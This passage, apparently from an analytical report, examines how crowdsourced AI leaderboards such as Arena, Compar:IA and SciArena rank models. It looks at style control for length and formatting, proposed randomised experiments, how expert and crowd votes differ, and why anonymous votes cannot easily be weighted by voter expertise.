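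One argument for putting the adjusted ranking first is that it discourages padding, whether or not it measures quality better. If long answers win votes and the site does not correct for length, developers have a reason to pad. But style control also reduces the reward for adding a useful warning, so the argument is strongest where most of the extra text is waste.

### Arena's default ranking

Arena appears to show the style-controlled text ranking by default. LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks benchmark scores, labelled that version the "default view" in October 2026. In an earlier 2026 post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the top ten on Arena's site was missing from the style-controlled data. A staff member then added it, which also suggests that the site and the data are supposed to match.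 The 34-point gap across the top fifteen text models in November 2026 is therefore probably a difference in adjusted scores.

LMArena seems to have made style control the default between April and mid-July 2025. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from about April 2025 puts the raw rank first and the style-controlled rank in the next column. In May, LMArena described style control as a feature of the site, without calling it the default. On 26 August, LMArena announced that the search ranking would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style affected search votes differently. That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. The changelog goes back to 14 July 2025 and does not record the switch, so it probably came earlier.

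Arena's leaderboard dataset includes text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. But Arena's March 2026 guide for visitors explains that the score reflects "battle outcomes" and doesn't mention the adjustment. A visitor who relied on the guide would not know that a model could win more battles than another and still rank lower because its answers were longer.

There is no sign that Arena ran the randomised trials it proposed in 2024. In April 2025, LMArena still described its analysis as observational and warned of unobserved confounders. The changelog lists no such trial up to late October 2026, although the company could have run one without publishing it.

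### An experiment on presentation

An experiment could settle much of this by showing voters the same content with randomly varied presentation. Bold text is the easiest place to start. In battles where both answers use bold, the site would remove the bold formatting from one answer, chosen at random, before the visitor sees it. If bold makes no difference, the altered answers should win half of the decisive votes. Because the choice is random, a tendency for better models to use more bold could not explain a different result.

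With 10,000 decisive votes, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, small enough to detect an effect as large as the 2.6 points in the French regression. Compar:IA has collected roughly 6,500 decisive French votes a month, so it would need at least a couple of months. Arena's text ranking has averaged more than 200,000 votes a month since 2023, so Arena could finish quickly using only a small share of its battles. Either site would have to exclude these votes from its leaderboard, since the developers did not write the altered versions.

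Testing the effect of length would require three versions of each answer. One would be short, one would add sentences that repeat what the short version covers, and one would add the same number of words of relevant information. If the padded and informative versions beat the short one equally often, voters are responding to length itself. If only the informative version gains votes, they want completeness. Editors would have to check that the padding adds no information and isn't so clumsy that readers reject it for bad writing.

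A change in votes after adding bold would not prove a bias, because bold may make an answer easier to use. Researchers could test this by comparing how often readers find the main point with and without bold. They could also use pairs in which reviewers have already found an error in one answer. If votes shift toward the wrong answer when the bold is moved to it from the correct one, formatting is making the votes less accurate.

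*What Wins a Vote?* proposes randomising formatting in single exchanges and in longer conversations. If bold text wins votes mainly when voters have little other evidence, removing it should change more votes after one exchange than after several. With visitors' consent, the site could also record scrolling and time spent on each answer to see whether formatting directs their attention.

Arenas could then use the experimental values in the regression instead of those estimated from ordinary battles. In the mould example, if people cared only about the warning, padding would win no extra votes, so model A would keep its 70-point lead. If people simply liked longer answers, the adjustment would correctly remove the lead. But if A's extra paragraph recommended vinegar and voters chose it because they thought the advice was useful, A would still keep its lead, and only a check of the advice itself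 would put B ahead.

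## How expert and crowd votes differ

Expertise here means being able to tell whether an answer is correct, so it depends on the prompt. A physician knows that taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding, and will see that an answer calling the combination harmless is wrong. If the next prompt asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, she probably knows no more than other voters. Expertise often doesn't require formal qualifications. Anyone who can divide by 7 can check whether 91 is prime, and a beekeeper may know more than a biology professor about why a hive is failing.

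Care, time and general education also help voters, but they are different from expertise. A lawyer with no medical training could look up warfarin and find the warning in a few minutes, while a physician in a hurry could vote without reading either answer in full. A history degree may make someone a better reader, but it won't teach her about blood thinners. The "experts" in Wu and Aji's experiment, for example, had master's degrees but no particular knowledge of the subjects they judged.

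What a site should do depends on why crowd voters miss errors. If they do not check answers, the site could encourage them to check without needing to know who they are. If they lack the knowledge to spot errors, the site has to find people who have it. In most comparisons between experts and crowds, several of these factors differ at once, which makes the causes hard to separate.

### Arena's check in 2024

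In the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues, LMSYS compared crowd votes with expert judgements on 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. LMSYS asked them to fact-check the answers carefully with a search engine or other outside sources, and they spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

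The crowd agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. LMSYS concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap, which it put at 5 to 10 percentage points, to crowd voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

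For the pair of models that included Llama-2-13B, the crowd's agreement with each expert was 12 to 17 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. For the pair that included GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd agreed with Expert 2 more often than Expert 1 did, but each figure has a margin of error of about six points, which could explain the difference.

High agreement is also less impressive when one model wins most of the time. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and Expert 1 preferred it in 89.4%. If they had voted independently at these rates, both would have chosen GPT-4-Turbo in about 73% of battles and Llama in about 2%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for each pair of judges, ignoring ties.

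| Judges | Llama-2-13B: actual agreement | Llama-2-13B: expected from win rates | GPT-3.5-Turbo: actual agreement | GPT-3.5-Turbo: expected from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, the crowd and Expert 1 agreed no more often than their win rates alone would predict. The experts agreed with each other clearly more often than their win rates would predict. Ties would change these figures somewhat, but most of the agreement between the crowd and the experts evidently came from everyone preferring the much stronger model.

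The check still supports the ranking of these three models, since the crowd and both experts put GPT-4-Turbo ahead each time, but the experts' votes give it a larger lead. On Arena's scale, its lead over Llama-2-13B is about 250 points based on the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 based on the experts'. Its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is about 200 points based on the crowd's votes and 270 to 370 based on the experts'. If voters overlook some of the weaker model's errors, it wins a few battles it should have lost, which narrows the gap.

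A 300-point gap can shrink a lot without changing the order of the models. But the models at the top of Arena's table are now much closer together, and their mistakes are probably harder to spot than those of a small model from 2023. The check is therefore weak evidence of whether experts would rank today's leading models in the same order as the crowd.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of care. Arena's prompts ranged from poetry to programming to medicine, and no graduate student is an expert in all of them. These judges clearly differed from crowd voters in having instructions to check facts and taking several minutes to do it. A crowd voter with the same instructions might have caught many of the same errors.

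Crowd voters have one advantage over experts because they wrote the prompts. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Search Arena* that only the person who asked a question knows what it was for. In their check of 100 battles, three expert annotators agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreements may be voters' mistakes, and some may be experts misjudging what the voter wanted.

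### Citations in two arenas

Citations are a good test of whether voters look past an answer's appearance, because an answer can look well sourced when its sources do not support it. Search Arena, which opened in March 2025 as a section of Chatbot Arena, compares models that search the web and cite what they find. Miroyan and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 votes from its first seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, they had an AI model match each claim with the page it cited and judge whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of each kind of citation to the Bradley–Terry regression.

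*SciArena*, the arena for questions about scientific literature, reports a similar analysis but puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in a single category.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
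| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. If the coefficients are in the same units as Arena's, one standard deviation more citations of either kind would shift an even contest to about 57 to 43. In SciArena, supporting citations were associated with more votes and other citations with fewer.

Search Arena's voters may have approved of irrelevant citations without noticing that they were irrelevant. In such cases, Miroyan and colleagues found models inventing connections, citing pages on related subjects or drawing conclusions that differed slightly from the source. A voter would usually have to open the cited page to notice. This takes care more than expertise, although a specialist may recognise a cited paper and know that it found something else.

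SciArena first collected votes from a more select group of 102 researchers in the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, used AI tools to read scientific literature, and completed an hour of training. The site later opened to the public and now counts votes from anyone who accepts its terms and passes a check for abnormal voting.

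Three of SciArena's researchers reviewed 150 votes from this wider group. They judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. They could not assess the other 17, about one in nine, because they did not know the subject well enough.

The opposite signs for irrelevant citations are the best evidence here that expert and crowd votes differ, because a difference in units can change a coefficient's size but not its sign. However, the platforms differed in more than their voters. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved passages from scientific papers, while Search Arena's models find their own sources on the open web. Contradicting citations may also account for part of SciArena's negative coefficient, and an hour of training might make anyone more likely to check a reference.

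The difference in length preference is weaker evidence, because SciArena's standard format may explain part of it. Search Arena's crowd also cared less about length when a prompt asked for a simple fact, which calls for a short answer. For those prompts, the length coefficient was 0.156, close to the 0.141 among SciArena's voters.

### Votes by profession

Scale AI knows more about its voters than Arena does, because they are contributors whose résumés it has. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used those résumés to compare votes by profession on Showdown, the ranking inside Scale AI's chat application. An AI model sorted each contributor's most recent job title into one of 12 categories, and the researchers then examined 108,176 battles from May 2024 to November 2025.

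A test compared regressions with and without terms for profession to see whether those terms helped to predict the votes. If profession made no difference, adding the 209 terms would still improve the fit by about 209 on the test's scale by chance. The actual improvement was 392.62, or 304.65 when the regression also accounted for the prompt's topic. Improvements this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

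Professions therefore differed in which models they preferred, but this test does not measure how much they differed. With more than 100,000 battles, even a small difference would be statistically significant. In the clearest example, drawn from 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers gave all four versions of Claude 4.5 in the comparison higher scores than other voters did.

Engineers may rank Claude higher because they are better at recognising good code, or because they ask for different things. Gu and colleagues found that specialists asked harder questions in their own fields. Of the medical prompts from health professionals, 61.2% counted as highly difficult, as did 50.7% of the legal prompts from legal professionals. Specialists also asked about different topics within each field. Health professionals wrote 11% of all health prompts but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric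 disorders and less than 3% of those about exercise. If Claude's advantage is greatest on difficult coding tasks, engineers would rank it higher even if everyone judged code equally well.

Adjusting for broad topic does not solve this problem, because a question about a sore knee and one about preparing a patient for surgery both count as health. To isolate expertise, researchers would have to show the same battles to different groups. Physicians and lawyers, for example, could judge the same answers about warfarin and contract clauses, with the same time limit and access to a search engine. Each group would be the experts on half of the prompts. If each did better in its own field, a general difference in carefulness or education could not explain the result.

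A job title is also only a rough guide to expertise. A dermatologist may know little about psychiatric drugs, and someone who now manages a shop may have spent 20 years writing software.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in finding that professions vote differently. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the data-labelling company launched a competitor to LMArena whose selling points include rankings by profession. Those rankings would have little value if all professions voted alike. The finding is plausible, but an independent analysis of the votes would make it more convincing, especially if it reported the size of the differences.

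### How far experts agree with each other

If experts often disagree, one expert's vote cannot serve as the correct answer. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers, from doctoral students to professors, compared research proposals written by AI systems. Each comparison went to someone who had reported expertise in the topic. The researchers cast more than 6,000 votes without knowing which system wrote each proposal.

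At least two researchers judged each of 3,888 battles, and their verdicts on overall quality agreed 56.8% of the time. They had four verdicts to choose from, including "tie" and "both bad", which made agreement harder than it would have been with two. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers agreed least about whether a proposal was feasible (53.8%).

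Experts in SciArena agreed much more often. When a second researcher with a similar background judged 400 of the battles, the two verdicts matched 82% of the time. Both arenas offer the same four verdicts, but SciArena's voters rarely used "tie" or "both bad", which made matching easier. The tasks also differ, since researchers can check a summary of published papers against the papers but can't yet check whether an untested idea will work.

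SciArena also asked researchers to judge some battles again after at least two weeks, and they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Two researchers with the same preferences and this level of consistency would still disagree in about 6% of battles. Researchers disagreed with each other in 18%, so about two-thirds of their disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in what they want from an answer.

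Peer review shows a similar pattern. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines how reviewers for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, combined their scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating. Contribution mattered most by far, but all three counted. Using a simplified model of the process, the paper estimates that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer weighed the three scores the same way. Two experts can therefore agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether to accept it.

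A ranking can be stable even when voters disagree over individual battles. Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking 200 times, each time using a random half of the researchers, and found an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. Leaving out one field of computer science at a time gave a correlation of 0.998. Differences between individual researchers mostly cancelled out over thousands of votes.

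The gaps between systems also helped keep the ranking stable. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,099.5 on its own and 1,276.5 as part of a research agent, a difference of 177 points. The same amount of disagreement would have made a ranking with gaps of only a few points much less stable. This test also would not reveal a bias that most of the researchers shared.

### Whether experts resist presentation

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to doubt some critics' assumption that experts, unlike crowd voters, would see past length and tone. The researchers took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put them to ChatGPT. Three licensed health professionals then compared each physician's reply with ChatGPT's without being told who had written them, which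 gave 585 evaluations.

The professionals preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good for quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6%. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

Length seems to have made some difference. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. Most of these longer replies were still much shorter than ChatGPT's, so the comparison does not show what would happen at equal length. Longer replies from physicians may also have been more complete.

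The published examples show both useful detail and an appealing, kind manner. In one, a person had splashed bleach in an eye. The physician said they would probably be fine and should flush the eye. ChatGPT explained how to rinse it, for how long, and which symptoms needed urgent attention. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, and the extra detail was a good reason to prefer it.

All three evaluators also preferred ChatGPT's reply to someone who had hit his head, although on average they rated the physician's reply higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5). They rated ChatGPT's far higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). These professionals apparently chose a kinder reply over a slightly more informative one, though a single example with three evaluators is weak evidence.

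On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's short reply. The physician wrote that a cough that is worse at night might be mild asthma and that an inhaler could help. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and cough medicine. A professional can see the value of the asthma suggestion, but a patient might easily prefer ChatGPT's longer list.

The study does not show that the professionals chose less accurate replies, because they considered accuracy as part of quality rather than scoring it separately. They were also coauthors of the paper and may have recognised ChatGPT's style, even though Ayers and colleagues removed phrases that identified it as an AI. Brief replies from Reddit volunteers are also an undemanding standard. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Reddit physicians' replies received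 more negative ratings than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten areas.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports a repeat of the comparison in which a large online sample of laypeople also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. Replacing the crowd with professionals might therefore change the result very little for everyday health questions.

On harder questions, professionals can reach the opposite verdict. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to complex questions about drug treatment, which came mainly from physicians. Evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers and rated the physicians' information much higher. Expertise probably matters most for questions like these, where an answer can sound competent to a layperson and still contain a serious mistake.

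Experiments on explanations in psychology show that experts do resist one kind of presentation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some versions also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing, for example that scans showed activity in a particular circuit.

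The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and, despite their course, to the students. It did not have this effect on the experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained it.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, from those who had not finished school to professors of neuroscience and related fields. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But experts were not significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave high ratings to explanations that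 only restated the result. Only 84 participants had at least a doctorate in the field, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues found a large gap between experts' ratings of good and bad explanations.

These results are compatible with those of Ayers and colleagues. Expertise should protect voters best against false or irrelevant content in their own field, and less against length and warmth. A neuroscientist knows that the remark about the brain explains nothing, but medical knowledge does not make a kind tone less pleasant or show that a long reply is bad when the extra sentences are correct. The citation results fit this explanation, since a researcher in the field can recognise an irrelevant reference.

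### When expertise should change a ranking

Experts and the crowd can disagree on many battles and still rank the models in the same order. If crowd voters miss errors at the same rate for every model, the more accurate model stays ahead, but by less. For example, if experts would give the better model 55% of the votes and the crowd gives it 53%, it takes nearly three times as many crowd votes to show with the same confidence that the model is better.

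Crowd and expert votes can rank two models differently when one model's errors are harder for laypeople to spot. Suppose a tenth of battles are about medicine. Physicians would prefer model A in 60% of these because model B gives confident but mistaken advice about drug interactions. Crowd voters miss most of the mistakes and choose A in only 45%. On every other subject, the two models are equally good and each wins half the battles.

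| Ranking | Crowd votes | Physicians judge the medical battles |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine only | A trails by 35 points | A leads by 70 points |
| All subjects | A trails by 3 or 4 points | A leads by 7 points |

Using physicians' votes changes model A's score by 105 points in the medical ranking but by only about 10 in the overall ranking. Ten points could still change several positions at the top of Arena's table, but the case for expert votes is much stronger when people will use the ranking to choose a model for medical advice.

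Experts should judge answers to other people's questions as well as their own. Health professionals wrote just 11% of the health prompts in Scale AI's data, and legal professionals wrote under 4% of the legal ones. A medical ranking that counted only professionals' own battles would mostly show which model is best for clinicians. Finding out which model gives patients the most accurate advice would require physicians to judge answers to patients' questions.

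Whose judgement to use also depends on the ranking's purpose. If the ranking is meant to measure accuracy and experts can establish which answer is correct, their judgement should replace the crowd's. Where informed people reasonably disagree, as they did over research proposals, a single expert's objection is a poor reason to discard a vote, but a consistent difference between many experts and the crowd would still be worth publishing. Patients can judge better than experts which of two correct answers about warfarin they find easier to follow.

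## Why anonymous votes cannot be weighted by expertise

To give physicians' votes more weight in a medical ranking, a site must be able to tell which votes came from physicians. Arena and Compar:IA cannot, for four reasons. They keep no record of what voters know. Their vote identifiers track a device, a connection or a short session rather than a person. Visitors normally write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. Most prompts come without an answer key, so the site cannot mark a vote right or wrong.

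All four premises hold for most votes, but some have exceptions.

### What the two sites record

Visitors can apparently vote in Arena's ordinary text battles without an account. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in November 2026, tells visitors to type a prompt and vote, and doesn't mention signing in. Arena's April 2026 list of features that require signing in includes direct chat, side-by-side comparisons of named models, and the image and video arenas, but not text battles.

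Some ranked text votes nevertheless come from account holders, because Arena creates some battles from ordinary chats in direct chat, where visitors have to log in. Arena could link those votes to an account. But opening an account takes only a Google login or a working email address, and giving a name is optional. Arena can recognise a returning visitor better by account than by network address, but an account does not show whether she knows anything about heart drugs.

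Arena's *Privacy Policy* lets the company collect much more, including age, location, biographical details, links to social media profiles, time spent on a page, and whether a visitor copied an answer. The list does not include professional qualifications or tests of knowledge. A biography or a linked profile could reveal a visitor's profession, but Arena probably has few of these details for most voters.

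Outside researchers have less data. The largest public log, released in August 2024, contains 1.8 million battles. It lists the models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language, some text lengths and a scrambled code for the voter, but no prompts or answers. Two smaller releases, of about 106,000 and 136,000 votes, do include the answers.

Compar:IA records less about its voters than Arena does. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that, without ages, professions or education levels, they cannot weight votes to correct for an unrepresentative crowd. They may later add optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. Familiarity with AI would be a poor guide to expertise, because someone who uses chatbots all day may not know whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

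| | Arena | Compar:IA |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in needed to vote | Apparently not for ordinary text battles; yes in direct chat | No |
| Link between one visitor's votes | Network address, or account if signed in | Short-term session identifier |
| Record of subject knowledge | None listed | None |
| Source of prompts | The visitor | The visitor; suggested prompts make up under 6% |
| Answer key | None; automated fact-checks on a sample | None |

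Some prompts recur on Arena. In July 2025 it reported that it was discarding most copies of very common prompts, which removed around 10% of votes. But two people who type the same question will usually get answers from different models. The video arenas were an exception when they joined the leaderboards in August 2025, because several people could vote on the same pair of videos. The site revealed the models' names after two votes, though, so at most two votes per pair counted.

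The fact-checks that Arena introduced in July 2026 come closest to an answer key. In principle, the company could use them to see whether a voter tends to choose the answer with fewer false claims. It would need many checked battles per voter, and it would learn nothing from answers whose claims the software cannot verify.

### Different crowds, same total

Suppose a medical question gets a short, correct answer and a long one with a serious mistake. Lay voters make up 85% of the crowd and choose the correct answer 40% of the time. The other 15% are experts, who choose it 90% of the time. The correct answer's share of the vote is:

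0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.475

It narrowly loses, with 47.5%. But the site sees only the total, and many other crowds would produce the same one.

| Experts in the crowd | Experts choosing the correct answer | Others choosing the correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 15% | 90% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. The calculation has three unknowns (the share of experts and the two groups' success rates), but the votes provide only one number. Ten million more votes would make that number more precise but would not show which row of the table is correct.

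If the site knew who the experts were, a small increase in the weight of their votes would change the result. Counting each expert vote about 1.4 times would produce a tie, and counting it twice would give the correct answer 53% of the weighted vote.

Linking each person's votes would help somewhat. Suppose everyone judges two such battles. In a uniform crowd, 22.6% of voters would choose the short, correct answer both times (0.475 squared). In the mixed crowd, 25.8% would, because the experts nearly always choose it. With three votes per person and enough people, a statistician could in theory work out that 15% of the crowd chooses the short answer 90% of the time and the rest choose it 40% of the time.

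But she still could not tell whether the 15% were experts or just people who dislike long answers. She also could not reliably assign individuals to the groups. Even someone who chose the short answer three times out of three would have a one-in-three chance of belonging to the larger group.

Arena's real votes raise a similar difficulty. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that votes between closely related AI models are more one-sided than Bradley–Terry scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive battles, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Similar answers may be easier to compare because they differ in only a few details. Or voters may disagree about a quality the two models share, such as a chatty tone, which would add noise to their results against other models but not to votes between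 the two. Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena's data cannot separate these explanations.

### A reliability score for each voter

Some statistical models estimate each voter's reliability from the votes themselves, without asking about qualifications. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a formula that adds one number per voter to the Bradley–Terry model:

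P(u prefers i to j) = σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two items, which on Arena would be two AI models. The function σ turns the gap between them into a probability, and γ_u is the reliability of voter u. A voter with γ = 0 chooses at random. If a voter with γ = 1 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, a voter with γ = 3 chooses it 77% of the time.

The calculation starts by treating all voters alike. It then alternates between estimating the scores and adjusting each voter's γ according to how closely their choices match the scores, until the estimates stop changing. Voters with a high γ have more influence on the scores. Xie and colleagues prove that this gives more precise scores than treating everyone alike, if voters differ in reliability and the formula describes how they vote.

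The model needs many votes from each person and a way to link them. Arena's 2024 log partly meets these requirements because it has a code for each voter and everyone judges the same pool of models, but it has only about 3.7 votes per code. The most active 1% of codes have roughly 60 votes each, which is enough to estimate, to within about 12 percentage points, how often a voter chooses the stronger model.

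The prompts also affect the estimate of γ. A careful voter who asks only easy questions will often see two good answers and choose between them arbitrarily, which gives her a low γ. Another voter may get a high γ because she asks questions that weak models cannot answer.

A more serious problem is that γ measures agreement with scores that come from the crowd. In the medical example, the majority prefers the long, mistaken answer. Lay voters agree with the majority 60% of the time and experts only 10%. If every battle were like this, the model would rate the experts as the worst judges. Removing their votes would cut the correct answer's share from 47.5% to 40%.

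Weighting by agreement can work when the crowd is usually right. Suppose the mistake is easier to spot in most battles, so the majority is wrong in only one out of five. Lay voters side with the majority 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, while experts choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. Experts then agree with the majority 74% of the time overall, so they get more weight than lay voters, even in the battles where the majority is wrong. If the majority were wrong in more than 37.5% of battles, experts would get less weight than lay voters. A site cannot tell whether the majority is wrong that often without checking some answers.

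*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding expert and two generalists compare answers to a coding problem. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a subtle, fatal bug. The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while each generalist does so only 15% of the time. Pooling their votes equally gives A a 31% chance of beating B, however many votes they cast. Giving each judge a single positive reliability number, γ, cannot fix this, because γ only changes how consistently a judge follows the shared ranking, and the expert disagrees with the generalists about which answer is better.

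Their own method adds a term for disagreement:

ln(odds that judge k prefers i to j) = γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + u_k(v_i − v_j)

The μ values are the consensus scores. Each v describes how much an answer has of some quality that the judges value differently, and u_k describes how much judge k likes that quality. In the coding example, the consensus scores favour B for all three judges, but the part that depends on u_k and v is large enough to reverse the order for the expert. The method can therefore report her ranking separately from the consensus.

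It does not show whose ranking is right. We know the first judge understands code only because Yu and colleagues say so. They also stress that γ measures sensitivity to the consensus, not a judge's overall quality.

The method is designed for a panel whose members each make many comparisons. Its main version requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the items, directly or through a chain. With the 427 models in Arena's text ranking, each voter would need at least 426 battles. A variant relaxes this requirement but needs extra assumptions.

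### What repeated votes can show

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed some of Arena's voters for months through the codes in the 2024 log. The paper covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Any change in the verdicts on such a pair would have to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran the models.

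The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. To find out whether new, harsher voters caused the rise, Chen and colleagues looked at 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month. These were 6% of the codes but accounted for 29% of the votes. Within the same code, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Within the same code and the same pair of models, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though that estimate comes from just 11,642 votes.

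Voters who arrived later were also harsher. With each later month of arrival, a voter's first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". They had probably grown used to better models, on Arena or elsewhere.

Harder prompts seem to explain only a small part of the trend. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject flags, difficulty and length reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The log has no prompt text, so subtler changes in the prompts could still have contributed.

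The study shows that a site can detect a change in its voters without knowing who they are, but not whether they became better judges. Voters might have noticed more mistakes, or noticed the same mistakes and become less willing to accept them. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, so there is no sign that voters got better at telling good models from bad ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the votes determine which model counts as stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two explanations.

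The codes come from network addresses, so they track people only roughly. A physician and her teenage son may share a code at home, and she may have another at the hospital. A reliability score based on the home code would mix her votes with his and miss the ones she casts at work.

Arena already uses voting patterns to exclude some people. In 2024, LMSYS described a test that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a small trial, the stricter version caught 13 of 25 users who had typed garbled text or repeatedly sent "hi", and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns to filter out arbitrary votes.

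This is a simple form of weighting: some voters count fully and others not at all. It works without names because random voting leaves a recognisable pattern. Expertise may leave a pattern too, but mainly one of disagreement with the crowd, so an expert could look anomalous. The trial did not test the method on experts who disagree with the majority.

### Arena Expert

In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking that uses only the 5.5% of its prompts selected for specificity and depth of reasoning. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a similar, earlier category, with criteria such as whether a prompt asks for a specific output and requires knowledge of a field. That category now includes about a third of all prompts.

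LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' scores in the general and expert rankings in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points in the expert ranking and Grok 4.1 lost 25.

| Model | General score | Expert score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

The general scores imply that Claude would win about 49% of its battles with Grok. The expert scores imply 65%.

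LMArena attributes such differences to experts' higher standards and describes the data as the hardest prompts "from expert users", but it selected the prompts without checking the users' expertise. Claude may be better than Grok at difficult questions, in which case its lead would grow even if the same people judged both sets of battles. Harder questions alone could also explain why models that reason at length before answering did better in the expert ranking, with a median gain of 15 points, while other models had a median loss of 9.

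A hard prompt does not show that its author can judge the answers. A student might paste in a graduate-level physics problem because she cannot solve it, and the prompt could easily qualify as hard because it is specific and requires several steps of reasoning. Her professor might test the models with a one-line question that sounds simple but has a common wrong answer. That prompt could be left out, even though he would spot the mistake at once.

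Experts probably write a larger share of the hard prompts than of the easy ones. In Gu and colleagues' data, 61.2% of health professionals' medical prompts were highly difficult, but professionals wrote only 11% of all health prompts. Assuming both figures apply to the same set of prompts, professionals wrote most of the highly difficult ones only if fewer than about 8% of everyone else's prompts were highly difficult. That seems unlikely, since patients and carers often have complicated questions.

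The 85-point gain may also be imprecise. Arena added Claude Opus 4.5 to the text ranking only five days before the date of the data. If the model had 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, which gives a margin of error of roughly 40 points.

Arena Expert is still useful to someone who asks difficult questions and wants to know which model other people preferred on similar ones. To find out whether it also reflects expert judgement, Arena could show a sample of these battles to verified specialists and compare their choices with the original votes.

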